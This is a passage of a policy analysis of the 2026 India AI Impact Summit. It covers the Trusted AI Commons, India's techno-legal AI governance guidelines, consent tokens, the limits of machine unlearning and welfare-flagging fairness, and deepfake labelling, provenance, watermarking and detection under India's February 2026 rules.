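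### Whether it is a commons

In everyday speech, a commons is something everyone may use. Researchers who study commons usually mean a resource that a community also governs, as when villagers sharing a pasture agree on how many animals each family may graze.

In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) apply this stricter meaning to technology. Open access lets people copy and change a tool, but a commons, they argue, must also return value to the communities that produce it and give them a say in its future, upkeep and red lines. Without this, they fear "commonswashing", in which small countries build shared resources in good faith and large AI companies use them for free. They mention Wikipedia, which volunteers write and which AI companies' crawlers now burden with heavy traffic. Wikipedia has begun to charge such companies for convenient access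 to its data, though its articles remain free to reuse.

The argument about the Global AI Impact Commons also applies to testing tools. The planned steering group makes the Trusted AI Commons a little more than a list. Because the group is informal, its members might let contributors set the licences, admit and remove tools, and settle disputes, or they might just hear a progress report twice a year. The repository is therefore not yet a commons in the stricter sense.

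Under the framework, governments would share ways of testing AI, but companies would still own the models and decide what to do with them. CPPR commentator Varsha Radhakrishnan therefore overstates the framework's scope when she describes it as an attempt to govern responsible AI as a shared resource.

There is less reason to fear that companies will exploit shared tests than shared training data. If a company downloads Tanzania's test, finds that its chatbot fails and fixes the chatbot, Tanzanian women benefit. But the company could also train the chatbot on the test questions, which would raise its score without making its advice much safer and would spoil the test for other countries. A licence could forbid this. Chandrasekhar and Ávila describe new licences that require users to give something back, either money for maintenance or a share of their infrastructure. However, a small secretariat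 would struggle to enforce such terms against large companies.

Their point about maintenance is stronger. They cite research estimating that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist, yet volunteers do much of the maintenance. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for some of it with public money. The Commons would probably gain more from a modest, similar fund than from another call for tools, because a test that nobody updates soon becomes misleading.

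### Repositories as diplomacy

Basu's objection is about India's motives. During its G20 presidency, India offered to host a repository of digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. At the United Nations, it has promoted a portal for countries to cooperate on cybersecurity. Basu calls this "repository diplomacy" and considers the results so far modest. He argues that India takes this approach because it needs technology partners on all sides, and a firm position on how to govern AI or the internet could offend one of them. A portal, in his view, lets India act as a leader of developing countries without taking sides. As evidence that India avoids such choices, he notes that it has voted for both American and Russian resolutions on conduct in cyberspace.

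This is a plausible account of why Indian diplomats like repositories, but repositories can still be useful. Basu says that developing countries can benefit from open information that comes without conditions, and he credits India's cybersecurity portal with getting a UN arms-control forum to discuss their practical needs. The motive gives more reason to worry about upkeep, because India got most of the diplomatic credit for the Commons when leaders recognised it in February and will get much less for maintaining it.

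Basu also warns that listing a best practice does not give countries the funding and technology transfer they need to develop and use it, and says a portal should publish criticism alongside success stories. The second point applies mainly to the Impact Commons, since governments like to submit projects that make them look good. Testing tools carry less of this risk because a good test can embarrass the government that runs it. Even so, the Commons should state the languages and patient groups on which developers have tried each test. Otherwise the Tanzanian official might take a benchmark for British patients as proof that a chatbot is safe in Dodoma.

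If India used the repository to avoid a stronger commitment, that commitment was most likely the funding facility, which Abhishek Singh had put on the agenda and which then disappeared. But there is no sign that governments were ready to pay for the facility and chose the repository instead. The Commons displaced very little if the realistic alternative was no money and no repository.

### Low demands and wide support

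Amba Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She told AFP, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, that the declaration's wide support, especially from the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

Her reasoning works less well for the framework, which the United States declined to endorse even though it requires no more of governments than the declaration does. Whether the United States signs a text is therefore a poor guide to how much the text requires. Its decision may depend more on whether American officials see an international project as a step towards global governance.

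Ravindran defended the guidance note by arguing that a prescriptive text would have lost almost all its supporters. The same defence could be made of the Commons, and there was real interest in sharing tools. Casovan recalls in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that people in New Delhi emphasised cooperation and shared tools much more than she had expected. But the framework's demands were low, and it still drew only 22 countries.

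Unlike a treaty, which depends on signatures, a repository depends on people who contribute good tests, keep them up to date and use them. Asking little of participants helps, because a university lab will share a benchmark more readily if it isn't liable when someone misuses it. But a government that endorses the repository and neither contributes nor tests anything adds nothing to the collection.

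Without proposing a treaty, India could have asked for slightly more, such as having each endorsing country promise one test in one of its languages and name an institution to maintain it. Some of the 22 would surely have dropped out. If ten had stayed, the Commons could have had ten tests in languages that developers often neglect, and the Tanzanian official would have had a better chance of finding one she could use.

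## The guidance note and techno-legal governance

The Trusted AI Commons might help an official discover that a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Whether she can act on this depends on her country's laws, skills and institutions, which the working group addressed in its other document, the guidance note.

The note has received little attention. South Centre reviewed the summit's outcomes in May 2026 and included even a playbook on resilient infrastructure, but it left out the note, which IndiaAI lists as a separate document.

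### Questions for a national AI policy

In the Singh and Ravindran interview, Ravindran said the note was neither a framework nor a policy that a country could simply adopt. Some of the issues it lists concern regulation, and others what he calls enablement, which means giving people and institutions the means to build and use AI. His examples are capacity building and the supply of computing power. He didn't say which parts of India's regulatory system the drafters carried over.

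Ravindran says the safety group spent time on computing power because developing countries have to care about enablement as much as regulation. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* give a better reason. Developers need test data that represents Indians to find out whether a system treats Indians fairly, and they need chips to run safety tests. The guidelines add that officials often lack the technical background to judge the AI systems they buy. A country without data, chips or trained officials may be unable to enforce a strict AI law.

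The drawback of "enablement" is that a ministry can also use it to count industrial policy as AI governance. India's subsidised national computing facility had over 38,000 chips by February 2026, with a target of 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary of the committee's text. A start-up could use those chips for safety tests, but it is more likely to use them to build a product.

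Ravindran's main reasons for prescribing nothing were that countries differ and that most supporters would otherwise have withdrawn. Two governments can therefore follow the note and do opposite things. On computing power, for example, Ghana could build a public data centre, while Uruguay could rent capacity abroad and spend the savings on training teachers. Both would have addressed the issue, and so would a government that considered it and decided to do nothing. The note can help a small ministry notice something it has forgotten, which is useful when writing a first AI policy, but it doesn't provide a basis for calling a policy bad.

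Ravindran also said that nobody had really produced this kind of guiding document before. This is hard to accept, because the OECD's 2019 principles came with recommendations to governments on research, digital infrastructure, skills and the policy environment, which are much the same subjects. He has a stronger case when he says that people in developing countries contributed a lot to the note, since most OECD members are rich countries.

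### What India's guidelines supplied

India's IT ministry set up the drafting committee in July 2025 and launched the guidelines on 5 November, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The working group therefore had a finished Indian text five weeks before it met in Chennai. Later official material gives the impression that the guidelines came out at the summit in February.

The committee adapted its seven principles from a report on AI in finance, published in August 2025 by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are trust, putting people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, understandable design, and safety and resilience. Ravindran was also involved in the central bank's work. Principles written for Indian banks thus appeared in the first draft of an international paper within months of the report's publication.

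"Innovation over restraint" is the most contentious of the seven principles. The committee prefers responsible innovation to caution "all other things being equal", but other things are rarely equal in hard cases. The principle doesn't help a ministry deciding about a chatbot that is likely to help many patients and harm a few.

The final note leaves out the principles, so the guidelines matter more as Ravindran's example of how one country might settle the issues.

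| Issue | India's answer |
|---|---|
| Computing power and data | Subsidised chips, a national platform for sharing datasets, and reliable data for testing |
| Skills | Training for regulators, police and officials who buy AI, and courses beyond the biggest cities |
| Law | Enforce existing laws and amend them where they have gaps |
| Risk | A risk framework based on evidence of harm in India, with voluntary measures and techno-legal tools |
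| Accountability | Liability that depends on a company's role, the level of risk and the care it took |
| Institutions | A new group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee, and the AI Safety Institute for technical advice |

The committee looked for gaps in the law and found at least one that few other countries would have thought of. India bans prenatal sex tests because of sex-selective abortion. An AI model that analyses medical scans might reveal the sex of a foetus, so the committee wants the government to review the ban with such models in mind. This supports Ravindran's view that countries have different concerns, although it doesn't rule out common minimum rules for the concerns they share.

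### What "techno-legal" means

The committee defines a techno-legal approach as one that uses technology to "embed legal requirements directly into system design". For example, a government can enforce a speed limit by putting up signs and fining the drivers its police catch. It can also require every lorry to have a limiter that stops the engine from taking it above 90 kilometres an hour. The limiter is techno-legal because the law imposes a duty, a device carries it out, and an inspector can check the device. If a haulage company fitted the same limiter just to save fuel, it would be ordinary engineering.

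The committee's more ambitious claim, that such designs make regulatory principles "automatically enforceable", goes too far because the designs react only to what they can measure. For example, the limiter does nothing when a lorry does 80 past a school, even though the lorry is breaking the law.

The committee would use techno-legal tools where regulators have a clear objective and many people stand to benefit. It thinks the tools work best when someone has already tried them. Its examples include labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, tools that protect privacy during model training, and transparency in automated decisions that affect people's lives or livelihoods.

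In an article for the Atlantic Council before the summit, Trisha Ray traces the idea to India's digital public infrastructure. The committee believes such infrastructure offers developing countries a cheap route to AI services with privacy and accountability built in. That may be true of countries that already have it, but a country without a reliable digital identity system would have to build one first, which is expensive and creates its own privacy risks.

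### One duty, from the rule to the check

India's most developed example of techno-legal governance is consent to the use of personal data. For instance, a lender may want to see six months of bank statements from a shopkeeper who applies for a loan.

1. **The legal rule.** Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, the lender normally needs her consent for a stated purpose.
2. **The technical control.** The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance, turns consent into a digital token. The token records who may have which data, for what purpose and until when. A go-between called a consent manager shows her the lender's request and creates the token if she agrees. Her bank's software releases the statements only on a valid token, so a request for two years of statements would fail.
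3. **The log.** The consent manager records the request, her answer and the transfer. India's data protection rules require it to keep such records for at least seven years.
4. **The authority.** The Data Protection Board of India enforces the act. If the shopkeeper complains, the board can compare the consent manager's records with the lender's.

This works well because each step depends on a question with a definite answer, such as whether a valid token covered those six months. The software can also do the job for millions of people at little extra cost, whereas a regulator with paper forms could check only a few. The law lagged behind. When the committee published its guidelines, the act was not yet in force because the government still had to issue the rules for it. The government issued them later that month, with a phased start.

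However, the log proves only that the lender received the statements with permission. If an analyst at the lender copies them into another folder and uses them to train a marketing model, no software checks for a token and the consent manager records nothing. The board would have to inspect the lender's computers to find out.

The committee discusses extending DEPA to the training of AI models, which would bring some of this use under control. It acknowledges that privacy-preserving techniques can lower a model's scores on some benchmarks, and that DEPA does little to govern what a model does after training. If the shopkeeper later withdraws her consent, the bank will send no more statements, but a model that has already learned from the old ones will keep what it learned.

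### Making a model forget

The IndiaAI Mission is paying for research on this problem. Its Safe and Trusted AI branch, which the OECD describes as developing guardrails for responsible AI, supports 13 projects. In an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government said the subjects include explainable AI (methods for showing why a system produced a result), governance testing and tools for auditing algorithms. An authority would need most of these before it could check compliance with a duty more complicated than consent. Researchers at IIT Jodhpur are working on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a model.

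Ray describes unlearning as making a system forget data without fine-tuning it or retraining the entire model. This definition is slightly too strict, because many methods for language models do use fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. One common approach runs the training in reverse on the unwanted text, which makes the model less likely to reproduce it, and then trains the model on other material to repair the damage. Developers do avoid retraining from scratch, which can take months and cost many millions of dollars for a large model.

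Removal is difficult because the model has no file of the shopkeeper's statements to delete. Training adjusts a huge number of numerical settings, and each record shifts many of them slightly. Ideally, unlearning would produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on her data. The lender doesn't need unlearning if it has only a small model for predicting defaults, because it can train a new one overnight without her data.

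The most convincing test of unlearning is to compare the altered model with one trained from scratch without the data. For a large model, this requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid, so researchers do the test on a small scale. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) taught a language model facts about 200 fictional authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Since the authors were invented, the model could not have learned the facts elsewhere. None of the standard methods they tried came close to matching a model trained without the facts to be forgotten.

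Asking a model about the deleted facts is a weaker test, because it may have learned to withhold answers it could still give. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then asked about others. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. They could not have worked out these other facts from the retraining, so the information must still have been there. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered knowledge without retraining. They compressed models by rounding off their settings, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. For unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, this raised the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that remained from 21 to 83 per cent.

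Newer methods may hold up better, but these experiments show a problem for anyone relying on unlearning to meet a legal duty: a record that the procedure was run doesn't prove that the data is gone. A company could truthfully log that it ran an unlearning procedure on 3 March, and the shopkeeper's data might still be recoverable on 4 March. To check, the Data Protection Board would need access to the model and people who know how to attack it.

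### Fairness in welfare decisions

The case for techno-legal tools depends on three claims: that the law can state a duty precisely, that code can apply it, and that an authority can check compliance with little effort. All three hold fairly well for the transfer of bank statements. They look much weaker for non-discrimination, which the committee also gives as an example of an objective clear enough for such tools.

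Suppose an Indian state uses software to flag households that no longer qualify for subsidised food. The software checks 1,000 households in a town and 1,000 in hill villages. In both places it flags 80 per cent of the households that no longer qualify and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that still do. The only difference is that more households in the town have stopped qualifying.

| | Town | Hill villages |
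|---|---|---|
| Households that no longer qualify | 200 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 70% |

In one sense the software is fair, because a family that qualifies has the same 10 per cent risk of being wrongly flagged wherever it lives. But an official who cuts off every flagged household will be wrong a third of the time in the town and 70 per cent of the time in the villages. The developer could adjust the software so that flags were equally reliable in both places, but then the error rates would differ. As long as the software wrongly flags some families and the two places differ in the share of households that qualify, it is mathematically impossible to equalise all of these rates at once.

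A law that forbids discrimination doesn't settle which of these rates should be equal. If neither the legislature nor the ministry chooses, the programmer who writes the code will have to. A defender of techno-legal tools could reply that an explicit choice is better than leaving decisions to officials, who may discriminate without ever writing down a rule. That is a good point, as long as the ministry publishes its choice and the villagers can contest it.

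A precise rule can still produce wrong decisions when code applies it to bad data. The state of Telangana denied food ration cards to families that owned a car, and used software called Samagra Vedika to identify these families by matching government records. In 2024 Al Jazeera reported that Bismillah Bee's family had lost its card because the software confused her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The rule was clear, and a log would have shown that the software followed it.

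Checking fairness also takes a lot of work, because the software's log doesn't contain the necessary information. To count the wrong flags in the example, someone would have to visit all 375 flagged households, or at least a good sample, and find out whether they qualify. To count the households that the software missed, they would have to visit some of the others as well. To check for discrimination by caste, they would also need to know each family's caste, which a welfare office may have good privacy reasons not to record.

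Code is more useful for enforcing fair procedures than for ensuring fair results. Before a household loses its ration, the state could require an official to examine the case and record a reason, and give the household 30 days to object. Software can block the removal until both have happened. An inspector can read the log and notice an official who approved 200 removals in an hour. This wouldn't make the flags in the villages more accurate, but it would have given Bee a chance to say that her husband didn't own a car.

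The committee recommends something similar, with human review at critical decision points. It also says DEPA needs to work alongside bias audits, transparency about how systems reach decisions, and special rules for sensitive uses. This position is much more modest and more defensible than "automatically enforceable".

### The fallbacks

Ravindran's concession that "the technology is not there yet" is a fair description of unlearning, which better methods might fix. It fits fairness less well, because people will still have to decide which families should bear the errors, however much the engineering improves.

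The fallbacks he named include self-regulation and voluntary commitments. The committee has in mind codes of practice, technical standards and certificates that companies issue for themselves, with stronger safeguards for riskier uses such as health and finance. It would reward companies that take part with public recognition, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test new systems with some protection from legal liability. It expects some of these measures to become compulsory as the industry matures.

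The committee relies on bad publicity, scrutiny by competitors and hearings before regulators or parliament to hold companies to their voluntary commitments. These pressures might work on a well-known bank, but they are less likely to worry an obscure contractor that sells flagging software to a state government. A lender that intends to misuse the shopkeeper's statements won't make any voluntary commitments.

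Incident reporting, the remaining fallback, is more promising. The committee proposes a national database where companies, public agencies and individuals could report harm from AI. It would also draw on smaller databases run by regulators and other bodies. Companies would report in confidence and without the threat of penalties, since the aim is to learn what goes wrong. Aviation authorities offer similar protections to pilots who report near misses. But harm from AI can be harder to recognise than a near miss, because a family that loses its ration card, for example, may not know that software was involved. The database also wouldn't get the card back. For redress, the committee wants organisations that use AI to run separate complaints systems in several languages.

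The database, one of the main substitutes for the technology, was not ready when the committee wrote, so for a while India had neither. The committee's action plan schedules a working database for the medium term, after the new institutions and the risk framework.

For the rest, the committee relied on existing laws, which it thought could deal with many of the risks if properly enforced. It concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law. But by September 2026 the government was saying that the country might need one, as Pattanaik (2026) reports in *From Guidelines to Law*. He recommends borrowing the EU's approach, in which duties depend on the level of risk, and holding the state to the same standard as business. Including the state would matter a great deal for welfare, where the state itself uses the software and companies' voluntary commitments don't apply to the officials who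 act on what it flags.

Regulators have begun to apply the guidelines to their own sectors. On 30 October 2026 the telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on AI in phone networks and services, with comments due by 27 November, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Other governments that follow Ravindran's suggestion to study India's guidelines as an example will find useful detail on skills, data and institutions, but India is reconsidering the advice against a separate law.

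## Deepfakes and content authenticity

The Indian government has made techno-legal tools such as labels for AI-generated content compulsory for online platforms. Under rules that came into force on 20 February 2026, the last day of the summit, platforms must label realistic synthetic images, video and sound, and remove unlawful content within hours. India asked much less of other governments, and the summit declaration does not mention deepfakes.

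### What India's leaders called for

In his speech on 19 February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for global standards and warned that deepfakes were destabilising open societies. According to the official text from PMINDIA, he said digital content should carry "authenticity labels", like the nutrition labels on food, so that people know what is real and what is AI-generated. He also saw a growing need for watermarking and "clear source standards".

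Food labels are an imperfect model for AI labels. An inspector can check a food label by buying a packet and testing it. Someone who makes a fake video to defraud pensioners won't label it, and if an honest maker adds a label, anyone can crop it out. An AI label also describes how someone made a video, not whether its content is true. An AI-generated animation of a dam can be accurate, and real footage of a flood can mislead people if the caption gives the wrong year.

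IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had raised the subject three days earlier, in a conversation with Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body. Vaishnaw said that India was talking to more than 30 countries about technical and legal solutions for deepfakes, according to Republic World's *In Talks With Over 30 Countries On Technical And Legal Solutions* (2026). Marketing Mind's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Global Action On Deepfakes at AI Summit 2026* (2026) reported that he also said "innovation without trust is a liability" and that the government was working on mandatory watermarking and labelling to protect the authenticity of human creativity. His ministry had already published its rules six days before. They make labels compulsory but not watermarks, which are one of several ways to meet the requirement to record where content came from.

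Film studios want to know who made a clip and whether they had permission, while voters want to know whether a candidate really gave the speech it shows. The rest of the programme offered some chance to address these different needs. *AI Impact Summit Commitments Must Counter 'AI Unreality' in Politics* (Gorman and Jagtiani, 2026) reports a handful of sessions on deepfakes and one on provenance, the record of where content came from and how it was changed.

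Modi and Vaishnaw mentioned labels, watermarks and sources together, and the Indian rules add detection. A visible label is a notice to the viewer. A signed provenance record is a history attached to the file. A watermark is a signal embedded in the picture or sound. Detection software estimates afterwards, from the content alone, whether it is synthetic.

### Visible labels

A label might be the words "AI-generated" on a video or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. Before a platform can show one, it needs a way to tell that the content requires it, and the label is only as reliable as that method. The uploader may tick a box, the file may contain data from the tool that made it, or the platform may run a detector.

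Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content even when they have promised to. In *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* (2025), Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported on an audit of 516 posts of such content on large platforms. Only about 30 per cent of the posts were correctly labelled.

Labels can also wrongly suggest that real photographs are AI-generated. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had labelled their pictures "Made with AI" after minor retouching because their editing software had left a trace of an AI tool in the file. Meta changed the label to "AI info", which was more accurate but less informative, since it could mean that AI had generated the whole scene or only removed a speck of dust.

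Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines and found that people became more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. Labels on AI content could easily have the same effect. If most honest creators label their synthetic videos, viewers may reasonably start to assume that unlabelled videos are real, which helps anyone who lies to the platform to avoid a label.

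### Signed provenance records

The main standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies. Newspaper photographers can use cameras that support the standard when they cover events such as protests.

1. The camera creates a record of the capture, usually with the time and the camera model. Under the implementation guidance from C2PA, every standard record must contain at least one action, which shows whether someone created the file from scratch (with a camera or an AI model, for example) or opened an existing one for editing.
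2. The camera calculates a hash of the image, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed even one pixel. It then signs the record, including the hash, with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The photographer brightens the picture in editing software, which adds the edit to the history, calculates a new hash and signs again.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted certificates. If somebody has altered the picture since the last signature, the hashes don't match.

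A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key made the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the scene was genuine. A camera will sign a picture of actors in police uniforms, or of a screen showing a deepfake.

The signing device can also have faults. In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function to get a valid signature on an image that the camera hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates. The revocation system worked, but every honest photographer who had used the service also lost valid credentials.

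More often, the record disappears. It is normally stored in the file's metadata (data kept alongside the picture), and many platforms drop metadata when they compress an upload. In *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post tested eight apps with an AI-generated video that carried a C2PA record. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, and users had to open the description to see it.

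Support for these records is better in the tools that create images than in the apps that deliver them. Gorman and Jagtiani report that major camera makers and Google's Pixel 10 phone now embed the records, that Photoshop lets creators include them, and that LinkedIn displays them on images. But the records are of little use to people who receive an image through a messaging app that removes them.

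The European Union has tried to stop some of this loss. According to IPTC, the news industry's standards body, companies that sign the EU's code of practice on AI content promise to keep existing marks, where technically feasible, when their AI systems turn one piece of content into another. The promise wouldn't stop a social network from dropping the record when it merely compresses a video.

Provenance records that survive can put people at risk. The time, place and device number in a record could help police find someone who filmed officers beating a protester. The C2PA standard allows people to redact some sensitive data and advises companies to make participation optional, but the World Privacy Forum points out that companies could override these protections when they build their own versions.

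### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a platform removes the metadata. In a simple version, an image generator has a secret key that selects 10,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels and specifies which pixel in each pair should be brighter. In an ordinary photograph, about 5,000 pairs will match the key by chance, usually give or take 100. The generator alters its image invisibly so that 5,600 match. Anyone with the key can count the matches and be almost certain that the image came from this generator, because so many would practically never occur by chance.

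If someone crops the image, compresses it and adds a little noise, perhaps only 5,100 pairs still match. About one ordinary photograph in 40 would score that high by chance, so the count is now only weak evidence that the image contains the signal. Modern systems use neural networks to hide and read a signal that is much harder to damage, but they still need a threshold for deciding when a match is unlikely to be chance.

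A clear watermark shows that a particular tool produced or altered the content. Content without one might be real, might come from another company's tool, or might have lost its watermark. A platform checking for ten companies' watermarks may need ten different detectors, so shared standards would help.

Attackers can remove watermarks without knowing the key. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that alters the image-wide patterns in which watermarks must be embedded. After the attack, even the most resistant schemes tested could be detected in at most 43 per cent of images. A forger can also try to add a watermark to a real photograph and cite it as proof that the photograph is fake. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* acknowledges both problems, and also that a watermark can hold only a small amount of data without spoiling the picture.

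The initiative, a group that promotes the C2PA standard, therefore wants to combine techniques. The watermark would contain a short identifier, which a reader's software could use to find the full signed record in an online database if a platform had removed the copy in the file. A fingerprint, a compact description of how the picture looks, would help check that the watermark and the record belong together. Fingerprint matches are inexact, so two similar pictures could be mistaken for each other, but a forger would have to defeat several protections. A European Commission study (2026) likewise found several promising techniques for marking AI images and video, but none that is a complete solution in every context.

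### Detection

A detector needs no cooperation from the person who made the content. Its developers collect many real and fake videos and train a model to tell them apart, using clues such as unnatural skin texture, lip movements that don't fit the sound, or statistical traces that people can't see. The detector scores each new video, and the platform treats videos that score above a threshold it chooses as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more real videos.

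A detector's score is an estimate based on the fakes in its training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on 88 websites in 52 languages. A standard measure of how well open-source detectors separate real from fake was 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than in older laboratory tests. The best commercial video detector classified about 78 per cent of clips correctly, which was worse than trained forensic analysts. Both fakes and detectors have improved since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. The gap between laboratory and real-world performance is more likely to persist, because people who make fakes will keep switching to new tools.

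Even a much better detector would struggle to screen everything that people upload. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 videos, of which 1 per cent are fake, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real videos. It would flag 9,500 fake videos and 49,500 real ones.

| | Fake videos | Real videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
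| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| All uploads | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags are right, or about 16 per cent. Real videos outnumber fakes by 99 to 1, so a 5 per cent error rate on real videos produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to cut that rate to just under 1 per cent. At five minutes per flag, staff would need about 4,900 hours to check them all.

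The same detector works well on videos that someone already suspects. If a fact-checking desk receives 1,000 suspicious clips and half are fake, the detector will flag 475 fakes and 25 real clips, so 95 per cent of its flags will be right. Detectors are therefore useful for checking doubtful videos and much less useful for filtering all uploads. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) mentions two detection tools that belong to the Indian government, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. An investigator who uses them on reported videos is much more likely to get a correct answer than a platform that checks every upload.

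### Three difficult cases

Suppose three items spread during an Indian state election. The first is a genuine video of a 2022 flood with a caption claiming that a dam burst this morning. The second is the Guwahati photographer's picture, which she has cropped and brightened. The third is a fake video in which a candidate tells supporters to stay at home. Someone made it on a private computer with a freely downloadable model that adds no mark.

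| | Real flood video, false caption | Lightly edited photograph | Fake from a tool that adds no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | None | None needed, though a platform may add one by mistake | None, unless the uploader admits it |
| Signed provenance record | May show the true date | May list the edits | None |
| Watermark | None | None, unless an AI editing tool adds one | None |
| Detection | Should come out as real | Should come out as real, with some risk of a false flag | May catch it |

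A detector could make the flood video more convincing, because a viewer who correctly learns that the footage is real may conclude that the caption is true too. A provenance record is more likely to help, but only if the phone made one in 2022 and no platform has removed it. Without a record, a fact-checker would have to search for earlier copies or ask someone who knows the area. A date on the screen would also help. In November 2026 the Indian government asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including the time-stamping of visuals, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). Time-stamps will do more than any watermark to address old footage on news sites, but they won't help when a relative forwards the flood video.

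Brightening a protest photograph is harmless, but cropping it can remove the police officer whom the protesters were facing. A provenance record can show readers that the photographer cropped the picture, and an editor with the original can judge whether the crop was fair. Watermarks and detectors can't do this because they only help establish whether AI was involved.

The fake video of the candidate can only be identified by detection. Its lack of a provenance record isn't evidence that it is fake, since most real videos don't have one either. Gorman and Jagtiani hope that provenance will become so common that content without it will "stick out like a sore thumb". This might happen with footage from large broadcasters, and viewers could then learn to distrust a supposed news clip without a record. It is much less likely for ordinary people's videos. A villager with an old phone may have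 the only footage of a beating, and a rule of distrusting video without a record would count against her.

### What the February rules require

India's IT ministry, MeitY, issued the rules on 10 February 2026 as amendments to its 2021 rules for online intermediaries, giving platforms ten days to prepare. *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or sends content on behalf of others, so the term covers far more than social media.

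The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". Rule 2(1)(wa), reproduced in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, defines this as images, video or sound that someone has created or altered with a computer so that they appear real. They must also depict a person or event in a way "likely to be perceived as indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". Text falls outside the definition, and so should an obvious cartoon. *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India* (Kumar, 2026) points out that the test depends on what viewers perceive, not on the technology. This is sensible, since a skilled editor can deceive people without AI, but it means platforms have to guess what viewers will take to be real.

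SCC Online (2026) summarises three exclusions: routine good-faith editing that doesn't materially change the meaning, the ordinary preparation of documents and teaching materials, and changes that only improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability. The photographer can therefore brighten the photo without labelling it, though a crop that changed the meaning of the scene might need a label. The new duties don't apply to the flood video, even with its false caption, because the video isn't synthetic.

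An intermediary whose tools let people make or alter synthetic content has two main duties:

- It must use reasonable technical measures to stop unlawful content, including sexual images of children, intimate images without consent, forged documents, help with making explosives, and deceptive depictions of real people or events.
- It must put a prominent label on the remaining synthetic content, or a spoken notice before audio, and embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism where technically feasible, including a unique identifier. It may not let users remove any of these.

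This division limits what labels can do. Because the law bans deceptive fakes outright, Modi's authenticity labels will mainly appear on the videos that worry people least, such as an AI newsreader or a reconstruction of a historical battle. The labels are useful to viewers, but most people who make such videos don't intend to deceive anyone.

Rule 4(1A) places an extra duty on large social media platforms. Before publishing an upload, they must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label the content if it is. A platform that knowingly allows or promotes unlawful synthetic content, or fails to act on it, counts as having failed in its duty of care. It then risks losing safe harbour, which normally protects platforms from liability for what users post.

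In the case of the fake candidate, the person who made the video lies on the form, and no watermark or record contradicts him, so the platform can rely only on its detector. If the platform sets a low detection threshold to protect itself, it will mislabel many real videos. With a high threshold, the fake may go unlabeled and look more credible because it has no label.

The ministry also shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints. The figures come from an unofficial copy of MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*.

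| What starts the clock | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An order from a court or authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, morphed images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests to remove content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

In the ministry's example, a platform that receives an order about a deceptive video at 11 am must disable it by 2 pm. The order must come from a court or give reasons, and a police officer who issues one must be at least a deputy inspector general. These deadlines apply to both real and synthetic content. The three-hour limit surprised companies because the draft that the ministry published for comment in October 2025 had kept the 36-hour limit, as reported in ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs*.

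### Later changes and court cases

The main duties have not changed since February. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected references to the criminal code. In August the government issued a statement on its deepfake measures, which IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes* (2026) covered. The three-hour and two-hour limits were already in force, although some of the coverage gave the impression of a new crackdown.

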